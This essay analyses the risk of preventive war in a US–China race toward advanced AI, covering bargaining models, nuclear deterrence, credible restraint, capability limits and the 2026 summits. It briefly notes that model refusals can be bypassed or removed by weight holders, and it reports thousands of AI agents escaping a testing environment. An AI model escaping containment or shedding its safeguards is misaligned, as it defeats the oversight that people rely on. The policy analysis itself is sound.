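Suppose the attacker must destroy 100 launchers and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. It would destroy all of them only 37 per cent of the time. If its chance for each launcher were 99.9 per cent, it would succeed 90 per cent of the time. Without a realistic test, the attacker could not tell whether its chance for each launcher was 99 or 99.9 per cent, and a single undetected flaw could make many of its strikes fail at once. AI could improve simulations of the attack,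 but Fearon points out that leaders would struggle to tell whether the new forecasts were better or just more misleading.

Even without advanced AI, the defender can also make the attacker's task harder by adding decoys, moving its launchers and choosing their routes at random. No AI can predict a coin toss in a private room without detailed information about the coin. Fearon draws here on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that no computer could combine all the sensor data a perfect first strike would require.

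A cyberattack on the systems that control nuclear weapons would face a similar response. Governments already largely isolate these systems from outside networks and could isolate them further. If an attack disabled them anyway, the effect would probably be temporary, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

Fearon considers a perfect defence even less likely than a perfect first strike. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence.

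People who expect more from AI can always imagine a superintelligence that defeats each of these measures, for example by controlling the minds of enemy leaders. Fearon compares such arguments to a game in which the players invent the rules as they go. He adds that if AI could do anything physics allows, racing for it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with that much power.

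Fearon's argument is persuasive about a state that has prepared its forces well and has time to adjust them, but less reassuring about the period before it has adjusted. New software can spread in months while new submarines take years to build, so a rival could be vulnerable for a while even if a countermeasure exists. Fearon accepts that AI might weaken existing nuclear forces and start a costly arms race, but he thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even then. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

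### What waiting could still gain

Fearon's chapter implies that his own bargaining theory is much less applicable to AI. In the earlier example, A benefited from waiting because it could credibly threaten to fight once its chance of winning had risen to 70 per cent. If B has nuclear weapons and war would reduce A's payoff by 2 rather than 0.1, war is worth 0.7 − 2 = −1.3 to A, so its threat to fight is not credible. A then gets 0.5 in each period whether it waits or signs a lasting settlement on even terms.

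B has no reason to attack in this case either. A war would do B far more harm than the prize is worth, and its nuclear weapons prevent A's growth from forcing it to accept worse terms. The weapons therefore make a preventive war less likely.

Nuclear states can still put pressure on each other by running risks. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose a nuclear war would do 100 units of harm to each country. If American leaders value overthrowing the Chinese government at 5 units, they should accept a risk of at most about 5 per cent to do it. If Chinese leaders value their own survival at 50 units, they should accept a risk of up to about 50 per cent to prevent the overthrow, and better American AI does not change either limit.

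Nuclear threats are not very useful in disputes over lesser issues. If a dispute is worth only 0.5 to each country, neither should accept more than about a half per cent risk of nuclear war. The country with more economic, cyber or conventional power may therefore get its way. Fearon expects that AI could help a state seize or defend territory of marginal value, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Trade terms and access to technology are plausibly lesser issues too.

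This greatly reduces the value of waiting. Suppose that AI would raise the American share from 0.5 to 0.8, but only on issues that make up a fifth of everything in dispute. Waiting would then gain the United States 0.06 in the second period, rather than 0.3. It should accept at most an 11 per cent risk of a disaster that destroys the second-period prize, compared with 37.5 per cent if waiting brought the full gain of 0.3.

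Taiwan does not fit easily into either group. Fearon lists it among the places a nuclear power might care about enough to risk nuclear war. But he also describes how AI that improved missile targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on the island. A shift in AI could therefore change what each side expects from a war over Taiwan, even if it would never let either country conquer the other.

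### What leaders believe

A leader who thinks Fearon is wrong could still start a war. In the same collection, Mueller argues that decisions to attack depend much more on what leaders expect AI to do than on what it can really do. In the earlier example of a limited attack, American dominance is worth −5 to China and the status quo is worth 0.5. Whether China attacks depends on how likely its leaders think it is that American AI will bring dominance, even if the true chance is zero. If the risk of nuclear war is 5 per cent, the attack is worthwhile once they see more than an 18 per cent chance of dominance. If the risk is 20 per cent, they must see more than a 64 per cent chance.

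Mueller uses "preventive attack" for any attack meant to hold back a rival, from a missile strike to a cyberattack or covert sabotage. He expects nuclear weapons to deter large, open attacks on AI facilities in either country. But a limited attack might not provoke a nuclear response, and a government that expects to remain unidentified may be hard to deter with any threat of punishment. A state that is losing the AI race might also accept retaliation against its own AI industry, because it has less to lose there.

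Two sets of American exercises give some idea of how much these beliefs matter. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes exercises in which participants imagined that China might reach AGI before any American company. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage were more willing to consider aggressive responses that could make a crisis more dangerous. In early 2023, the think tank CSIS ran crisis games with experienced national security officials and randomly varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, these differences in knowledge had no observable effect on the officials' strategy.

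The two results are compatible, because the CSIS players faced a rival that used AI in its existing security institutions, not one about to acquire AGI. Many people also took AGI much less seriously in early 2023 than they do now. Neither exercise shows how Chinese leaders would behave.

Chinese leaders may not feel threatened enough to attack now. Mazarr finds that most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy what they learn and put it to better use. An attack would then be counterproductive, and spying would be more useful. Chinese leaders may also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

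This calm could be temporary. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will follow American progress closely, but notes that doubts about whether today's language models can lead to superintelligence are more common among influential people in China than in the United States. If the doubters are wrong, China could discover late that it is far behind. A gap that had grown over several years would look like a sudden shift, and Beijing would have little time to respond in ways other than attacking.

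Researchers disagree about whether faster progress would be safer. In the same collection, Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is a long one in which neither side knows what the other can do. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, because it would give both sides clearer expectations. Brundage replies that speed encourages companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on what the open race reveals, because clear evidence that one side was about to gain a decisive advantage would remove the uncertainty but give the other side more reason to attack.

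### When the danger is greatest

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compare several ways AGI could lead to a preventive war and conclude that the probability is low in absolute terms. They name four variables in their revised report, which Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*. The table applies these variables to AI.

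| Variable | Attack more likely | Attack less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Large, fast and lasting | Slow enough for the rival to catch up |
| Effectiveness of an attack | AGI depends on a few vulnerable sites | Data centres are dispersed and protected |
| Cost of an attack | The attacker expects to avoid a general war | The attacker expects severe retaliation |
| Expected relations afterwards | War or extreme demands seem inevitable | The rival seems likely to show restraint |

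The danger of an attack is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets it first will keep the lead. They must also believe that an attack can stop a rival from gaining that lead without causing a general war, since such a war could bring about the fate they fear. The danger is lowest if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, as most earlier technologies did. These conditions resemble Levy's conditions for a preventive motive, but Burdette and Demelash give more weight to whether the attack would work. Germany in 1914 could hope to defeat Russia's army, whereas a strike on data centres might only delay a rival that still had its engineers and algorithms.

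The revised report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats the first version's finding that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The attacker would then be the leader rather than the state that is behind. This agrees with Copeland's view that the strongest state is the most dangerous if it expects to lose its lead.

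The difference may arise because, before anyone has AGI, a trailing state has to attack a stronger rival on the basis of a forecast. A state that already has AGI knows much better what AGI can do, and may have new means of stopping others from building it. Washington would therefore have to consider its own temptation to attack as well as China's, because the United States would be the declining state if it reached AGI first and expected China to follow within a year.

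### Making an attack less attractive

RAND's researchers mostly want to lower the chance that an attack would succeed. In the earlier example with a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war, Chinese leaders would attack if they saw more than an 18 per cent chance of American dominance. If dispersed and protected data centres cut the attack's chance of stopping the American project from 50 to 10 per cent, that threshold would rise to about 66 per cent.

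Mueller warns that protection is expensive and that an attacker can target whichever weak point remains. The American AI industry is already hard to cripple because it is large and varied, but private companies may resist protective measures that slow them down. Governments can also threaten retaliation, which costs less in advance than protection, but they would need to get better at identifying who is behind a covert attack. The leading state can also try to reassure its rival, though this works only if the rival believes it. Mueller's simplest advice to Washington is not to exaggerate the military power that AGI will bring, although companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to do so.

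In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy for the United States. They model it on Cold War measures that helped stabilise the nuclear rivalry by making both sides less vulnerable to a surprise attack. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter hostile forces that use AI. It would try to avoid disaster whichever country was ahead and keep its options open, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

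Mazarr proposes a similar policy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare American society for AI-assisted terrorism, cyberattacks and accidents. Mazarr considers these dangers more likely than a sudden loss of the balance of power. His policy depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. If one country made a sudden leap, the other might not believe that the promise still held.

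These proposals conflict with MAIM on whether AI facilities should be easy to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest leaving them vulnerable, so that each country can stop the other from seizing dominance. Mueller objects that making a large, privately owned industry vulnerable enough would be physically and politically difficult. RAND's researchers want to protect the facilities so that nobody is tempted to attack them. But protection also lets the leading country complete its rise. China could accept that if its nuclear weapons still deterred the United States, as Fearon expects. If Chinese leaders did not expect their weapons to remain a deterrent, American plans to protect data centres would give them a reason to attack before the work was finished.

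## Whether a future leader's promise can be believed

Chinese leaders would have less reason to attack if they believed the United States would never use a lead in AI to threaten China's survival. In the two-period model, a rising state that could bind itself to a lasting settlement ended 0.2 better off than one that had to fight a preventive war. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest look for ways Washington could bind itself to a narrow promise they call restraint. The United States would not threaten the survival of other states, even if AI made that easy, but it could still compete with them over everything else.

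The promise would have to cover American companies as well as the government. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Why a promise may not outlast the shift

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to believing such a promise. The power shift problem is that a penalty that would hurt the United States today may barely hurt it once it is dominant. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, a fine worth 3 per cent of today's output would be worth only 0.3 per cent. The type shift problem is that a government's aims may change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or leaders who never sought dominance may start to want it once it is within reach.

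To see how large a penalty has to be, suppose that peace without domination is worth 0 to both countries, and that each would lose 1 in a preventive war now. If the United States later dominates China, China loses 5 and an aggressive American government gains 3. A restrained government gains nothing.

If an aggressive government gains 3 by breaking its promise, a penalty of 2 won't stop it, because it still comes out 1 ahead. The penalty has to be at least 3. A penalty of 4 would be enough today, but it would fail if new wealth made the same loss hurt only half as much, or if a later government valued domination at 6.

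If the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive government, China has to judge how likely such a government is. China expects to lose 5 times that probability by waiting and 1 by going to war, so it attacks if the probability is above 20 per cent. In general, the threshold is c/V<sub>B</sub>, where c is China's loss from war and V<sub>B</sub> is its loss from domination. If the chance of Washington turning aggressive were 7 per cent each year, the total risk would stay just below 20 per cent for three years but pass 50 per cent within ten. A promise is therefore easier to believe if China expects to catch up soon, because the promise has to hold only until then.

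### Four kinds of costly signal

A government can try to show that it means its promise by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification, which distinguishes costs by when a state bears them and whether its later behaviour changes them.

*Tying hands* increases the penalty for breaking a promise later. A president could publicly vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, and Congress could require presidents to consult it before any first strike. But American voters may not punish a president for deceiving a rival if the country gains by it, and foreign governments may be unable to punish a dominant United States. Depending on its wording, a consultation law might also not cover an attack with AI weapons. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces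 and lasted more than a week, whereas an AI attack might involve no soldiers and end within days.

A state pays *sunk costs* at once, whatever it does later. Washington could, for example, pay for research on making AI models refuse to help conquer other countries. Suppose China will attack unless it sees such spending. A restrained government would pay up to 1, the cost of the war it avoids. An aggressive one would pay up to 4, because it would avoid the war and also gain 3 from domination. An aggressive government would therefore pay any sum that a restrained one would, so China learns nothing from the spending. American companies also want obedient models for their own reasons, so they might have done much of this research anyway.

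*Installment costs* are costs a state must pay in the future, whatever it does. If Washington committed to funding the same research every year, an aggressive government would keep paying until it was strong enough to attack.

*Reducible costs* are more promising, because a state incurs them in advance and recovers them only if it keeps its word. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A deposit of money would work less well, because an aggressive government could wait until it was repaid and then attack, whereas the chips could stay abroad indefinitely.

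The deposit must still be worth more than the gain from breaking the promise, so it might have to grow with the American economy. The United States might also take the chips back by force. If the host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on China, American forces would have to strike China and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking one country.

### Taking the option away

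No penalty would be necessary if the United States made itself unable to exploit its lead. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. American developers could build AI that lacks the ability to design decisive weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or AI that refuses to do these things even when its operators order it to. Weapons could have similar limits. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", which can fire only after an enemy has attacked. A missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace is a simpler version, since it only has to detect its location. An active shield has to detect whether a war has begun, and both sides would have reason to feed it false information.

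If China were sure that such a guarantee worked, it would have nothing to fear from a change of government in Washington. But it would have several reasons for doubt:

- Users still get AI models to do things that their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals.
- The United States might have other models, or other weapons, without the restriction.
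- An AI that does ordinary scientific research could invent something that the armed forces could use without any further help from AI.
- A restricted model could help build an unrestricted successor.

Developers could in principle make each model refuse to build a successor without the same guarantee. This would be very hard, and dangerous if it worked, because developers might then be unable to correct a model whose goals turned out wrong. At present, foreclosure guarantees look feasible for particular weapons but not for AI in general.

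### Why a rival's doubts make reassurance easier

The promise is hardest to believe if China is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think China is more likely to be unsure whether AI can give any country such an advantage, whether the United States will get it, and whether Washington would then use it to threaten China's survival.

Suppose that Chinese leaders put each of these three probabilities at 60 per cent, each conditional on the one before. They would then put the chance of domination at 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent, slightly above the 20 per cent at which they would attack. To prevent an attack, Washington would only have to lower their last estimate from 60 to 55 per cent. If they were certain of the first two, Washington would have to lower the last from 60 to 20 per cent. Weak signals, such as regular talks or appointing officials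 with a record of caution, might achieve the smaller reduction but are unlikely to achieve the larger one.

This advantage will shrink if AI keeps improving and China's doubts about the first two points fade. The United States therefore has reason to start early, particularly because reputations change slowly and foreign audiences can nearly always find something that fits their suspicions, as Mueller warns in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Some gestures could also backfire. For example, if the Pentagon announced special rules for weapons invented by AI, China might conclude that such weapons were coming.

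### Inspection and its price

Many of these promises are worth little unless somebody can check them. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why inspecting AI would expose more secrets than inspecting nuclear technology does. An inspector can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's army. But the same AI model can plan deliveries and coordinate drones, so an inspector trying to rule out military use might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces use it. Vaynman and Volpe say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, where two states may choose an unlimited race over inspections even if both would gain from a limit.

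One proposal is to make military AI easy to recognise rather than limit AI itself. The leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" with common standards for AI in weapons. Military systems might have to carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware or record their reasoning in a form that people can audit. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the standards to buy its military technology.

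Rockets provide a precedent for making two uses of a technology distinguishable. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos and kept the launchers above ground, so observers could tell them apart. Companies might cooperate for commercial reasons, as American chemical firms did when they faced losses of up to $600 million a year if they stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

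Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel could work only if no country could gain much, or for long, by cheating, and if the first to reach AGI did not gain the means to eliminate its rivals. Those conditions rule out the danger that restraint is meant to address. The cartel might therefore help two countries that stay close in AI, but it would give China little protection against an American breakthrough. A watermark also does not limit the underlying model's capabilities.

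### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies limit what their models can do. If the companies kept to such a limit, the coming shift in power would be smaller, so other countries would depend less on American good intentions. But those countries would need to know that the companies were complying.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested a common yardstick. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. If it gives the n tokens of a test text the probabilities q<sub>1</sub> to q<sub>n</sub>, its loss is

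L = −(ln q<sub>1</sub> + … + ln q<sub>n</sub>) / n,

and its perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as unsure as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

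Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each one. A promise to keep to these limits does not bind a company unless there is a penalty for breaking it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

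Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss.

His first objection is that loss misses whatever a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward good answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists some of his figures:

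| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that most planned AI laws were based on models improving through pretraining, while companies were turning to other methods.

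Kaplan's second objection is that companies can change the score by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. His third is that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

These objections are convincing against using loss alone, but they don't make it useless. A limit on hardware has to tighten as software becomes more efficient, while a limit on loss already accounts for efficiency gains in pretraining. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers a limit on loss much better than one on compute. OpenAI and Anthropic also agree that loss could be one measure among several.

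### Which promises an outsider could check

Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable and outsiders cannot reproduce them. An independent evaluator could test every company's models on a secret text, but would need access to unreleased models. Pachocki also admits that publishing a score shows competitors where OpenAI stands.

*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic promised to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. These promises are narrower than OpenAI's but easier to check, because they concern what the company does on particular dates. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan to give resident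 evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as the company's own risk teams have. The evaluators would track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company uses its compute.

| Promise | What an outsider would need to see | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips abroad as a deposit | The chips | Yes, but not how many remain at home |
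| Delay a training run | Records of compute use | Yes, with resident evaluators |
| Stay within a limit on loss | The model's score on a secret text | Yes, with access to the model, but the score misses reinforcement learning |
| Build no secret models | Every large data centre | Only with very intrusive inspection |
| Build AI that never helps dominate another state | Every model and all its successors | Not with current methods |
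| Never exploit a lead | The aims of future governments | No, so the promise needs a large enough penalty |

Resident evaluators may satisfy the American public, but Beijing has little reason to trust people whom Anthropic has let in. If China sent its own evaluators, they would see American companies' secrets. A neutral body could avoid much of this exposure by reporting only whether each model was within the limit. Beijing would still worry about models the companies never submitted for testing.

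## What the American and Chinese talks of 2026 show

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They did not agree to limit what either may build, so they never had to work out how to check compliance. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. Their statements around those meetings, and those of their officials, are evidence of who was delaying a broader settlement and why.

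### From Beijing to Washington

The United States and China last held official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. They planned a second round but never held it, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to resume the talks. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the governments would hold a dialogue, according to Dawat Media 24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance*.

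American officials wanted at least one round of talks on AI before Xi's return visit in September. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* describes their priority as a joint working group of officials with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. On 4 September, Laurie Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that such a round would take place in mid-September under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In the same story, a Treasury spokesperson said that no meeting was planned.

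Four days later the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry defended the practice as normal in the industry and threatened to retaliate if Washington punished the laboratories.

The separate round did not take place before the summit. Instead, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI during a weekend of talks in New York that also covered trade and rare earths. Before the talks, Bessent said he was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*), although the administration had flatly rejected calls to slow AI development.

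Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists what the two sides agreed. They set up an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The list does not include the working group that American officials had wanted.

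The White House published its own fact sheet, which includes the same dialogue and channel, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The fact sheet also says the two sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's list calls it AI throughout. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

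Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next meeting to produce an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, whose interests would not always coincide. Days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

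Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the guardrails as "minimum" rather than "joint". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI on the same day, so the guardrails he had in mind were probably modest.

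In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua does not say that Trump agreed to this, and it does not mention guardrails.

Bessent reported the most specific result in a television interview the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him first applying the agreement to "any military decisions" and later only to the launch of a "major military operation". The narrower version would let AI act alone in smaller operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has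 explained how the agreement will work.

| Date | Result | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| May | A new dialogue between the governments | Statements by officials of both countries |
| September | AI Dialogue, with an exchange in November | Both governments' published lists |
| September | Channel for AI incidents | Both lists, without a definition of an incident |
| September | Memorandum on military crises | Xinhua's list, as something still to be concluded |
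| November | AI to stay under human control | Xinhua's account, as Xi's proposal |
| November | "Joint" or "minimum" guardrails | Press reports |
| November | People involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview |

The September results are therefore more firmly established than the November ones, but the November agreement on military decisions would matter more if both sides kept to it.

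### Chinese reactions to the calls for a slowdown

The only prominent American proposals to limit AI capabilities that autumn came from companies. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the leading laboratories to slow down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported it within hours. Trump dismissed AI executives' calls for regulation as a "hoax" and said the country needed only a strong president, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

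In his essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He expected such measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). He wanted to bring China under similar limits on the pace of development, but he also treated the American lead as something to protect.

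The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Several Chinese analysts told the newspaper that a slowdown would make the American lead permanent. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the front-runners wanted to turn "short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers" (Global Times, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*, 2026). Liu Dian of Fudan University argued in the same article that established companies can absorb the cost of audits and safety tests more easily than newcomers, so the same rules would slow newcomers more.

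In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi Xijia, 2026), the industry analyst Ma Jihua says that a leader wants its rivals to slow down once its lead becomes harder to keep. In bargaining-model terms, Ma sees the United States as a declining state trying to settle before its advantage disappears. Ma also predicted that no company would really slow down. Anthropic's promise on 30 November to delay its next training run by at least six weeks is some evidence against that, but six weeks would do little to change a gap of several months.

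Xin Qiang, also of Fudan, objected more generally. He told Chen Qingrui (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". He worried that rivalry would make common rules harder to write, and did not reject such rules themselves.

A state-backed newspaper chooses which experts to quote, so these comments may not represent Chinese opinion. They fit what Amodei wrote about the American lead, but are less fair to Altman's proposal for a short agreement between the two presidents. Chinese officials were more guarded than the newspaper. Guo condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" but did not rule out limits. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, proposed one, telling state media that models should not improve themselves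 continuously without human involvement.

### Two delays to explain

The governments took from May to September to arrange any formal discussion of AI, and when they did talk, they announced no limits on capability. These two delays may have different causes.

The narrow measures that went ahead are weak evidence about the reasons, because almost any pair of rivals would have accepted them. In the earlier example of conflicting forecasts, the United States expected 0.8 of the second prize and China expected 0.5. Suppose an incident channel benefits each side by 0.02 because it makes them less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Both sides gain this whatever they expect to happen to the AI gap, so both sign.

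Unlike the channel, a limit on capability could leave a government worse off by its own forecast. If the limit held the second prize to an even split, the United States would get 0.3 less than it forecasts. If the limit froze an American advantage and left China with 0.4, China would get 0.1 less than it forecasts. Each government would refuse the limit that stopped it from gaining, but would still want the channel.

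### A leader holding out for better terms

Trump's reluctance to add guardrails fits the theory that a leading state puts off a settlement. But a government holding out for better terms has some terms in mind, and Trump named no lead at which he would sign. McGuire, by contrast, wants a lead of 18 to 24 months before a serious negotiation. Trump said he wanted to stay ahead, which is a reason to refuse limits at any time.

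It is also unclear whether the United States timed its pressure to gain leverage. It accused China of copying American models in April, shortly before the Beijing summit, and again in September, shortly before the Washington summit. In November it tightened chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting. But Bessent did not present the new restrictions as something China could negotiate away, and he said after the meeting that competition would not affect the military agreement. The FBI, the Commerce Department and the Treasury may have been pursuing separate policies.

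Some American opponents objected to the United States slowing down without China. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that the United States would lose its advantage over China under a moratorium, which is not an objection to a limit on both countries. Amodei called the possibility that China would not slow down the "toughest dilemma" in the proposal. Trump went further in Shenzhen and opposed global regulation as such. He appears to want few limits at home or abroad, rather than to be waiting for better ones.

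### A follower refusing second place

China has long resisted bilateral negotiations in fields where it believes it is behind, and has often demanded looser chip controls as a condition for talking about AI. *Deep mutual distrust* quotes an adviser to the Chinese government who thinks Beijing may no longer need that condition, because Chinese laboratories have released so many impressive models since April. One would expect a country that objects to negotiating from behind to become more willing to talk as it catches up.

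China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel in September, after Kimi K3 had narrowed the American lead in July. This does not fit well with Bessent's claim that China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead, which implies that China should have lost interest as the gap narrowed. Fear may also explain China's willingness. In September a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment. The gap narrowed and the incidents multiplied in the same months, so their effects are hard to separate.

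The larger problem with this explanation is that China never had to refuse a slowdown. The American government opposed one itself, and companies could not offer China a treaty. The Chinese commentaries therefore show how analysts would probably react to a one-sided limit, but not what Beijing would do if Washington offered one that applied equally to both countries.

### Distrust

The two governments distrust each other. Edelman, who has taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua University, told Brookings (2026) that such talks rest on "mutual interest" rather than mutual trust. American officials allege that China sends spies to unofficial meetings, while Chinese officials suspect that talk of safety is a pretext for preserving the American lead.

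But the distrust was at least as great in September as in May, so it does not explain why the governments could agree in September on a channel they had not set up over the summer. It also does not clearly explain the lack of limits. If distrust were the main obstacle, we would expect negotiators to agree in principle on a limit and then fail to agree on inspections. The published results contain neither a limit nor a plan for inspecting one. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition, and the September agreements support this for measures that reveal few secrets.

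### Politics and bureaucracy

Bureaucratic trouble better explains the summer's delay. Both presidents had endorsed the talks, but their officials could not arrange a separate round in four months. Officials had also failed to arrange the second round planned under Biden, when the AI gap and the American administration were both different.

The two countries have organised the talks differently. In 2024 the White House and the State Department led the American side and treated the dialogue as a national security and technology issue. China seemed to see it more as one way to stabilise relations, somewhat like earlier climate talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Several Chinese agencies oversee AI, so American officials have trouble working out whom to negotiate with. Seth Center, who led the American team in 2024, complains that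 China's "scripted" diplomacy does not suit such a new subject. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks the party might create a leading group on AI, which would centralise decisions.

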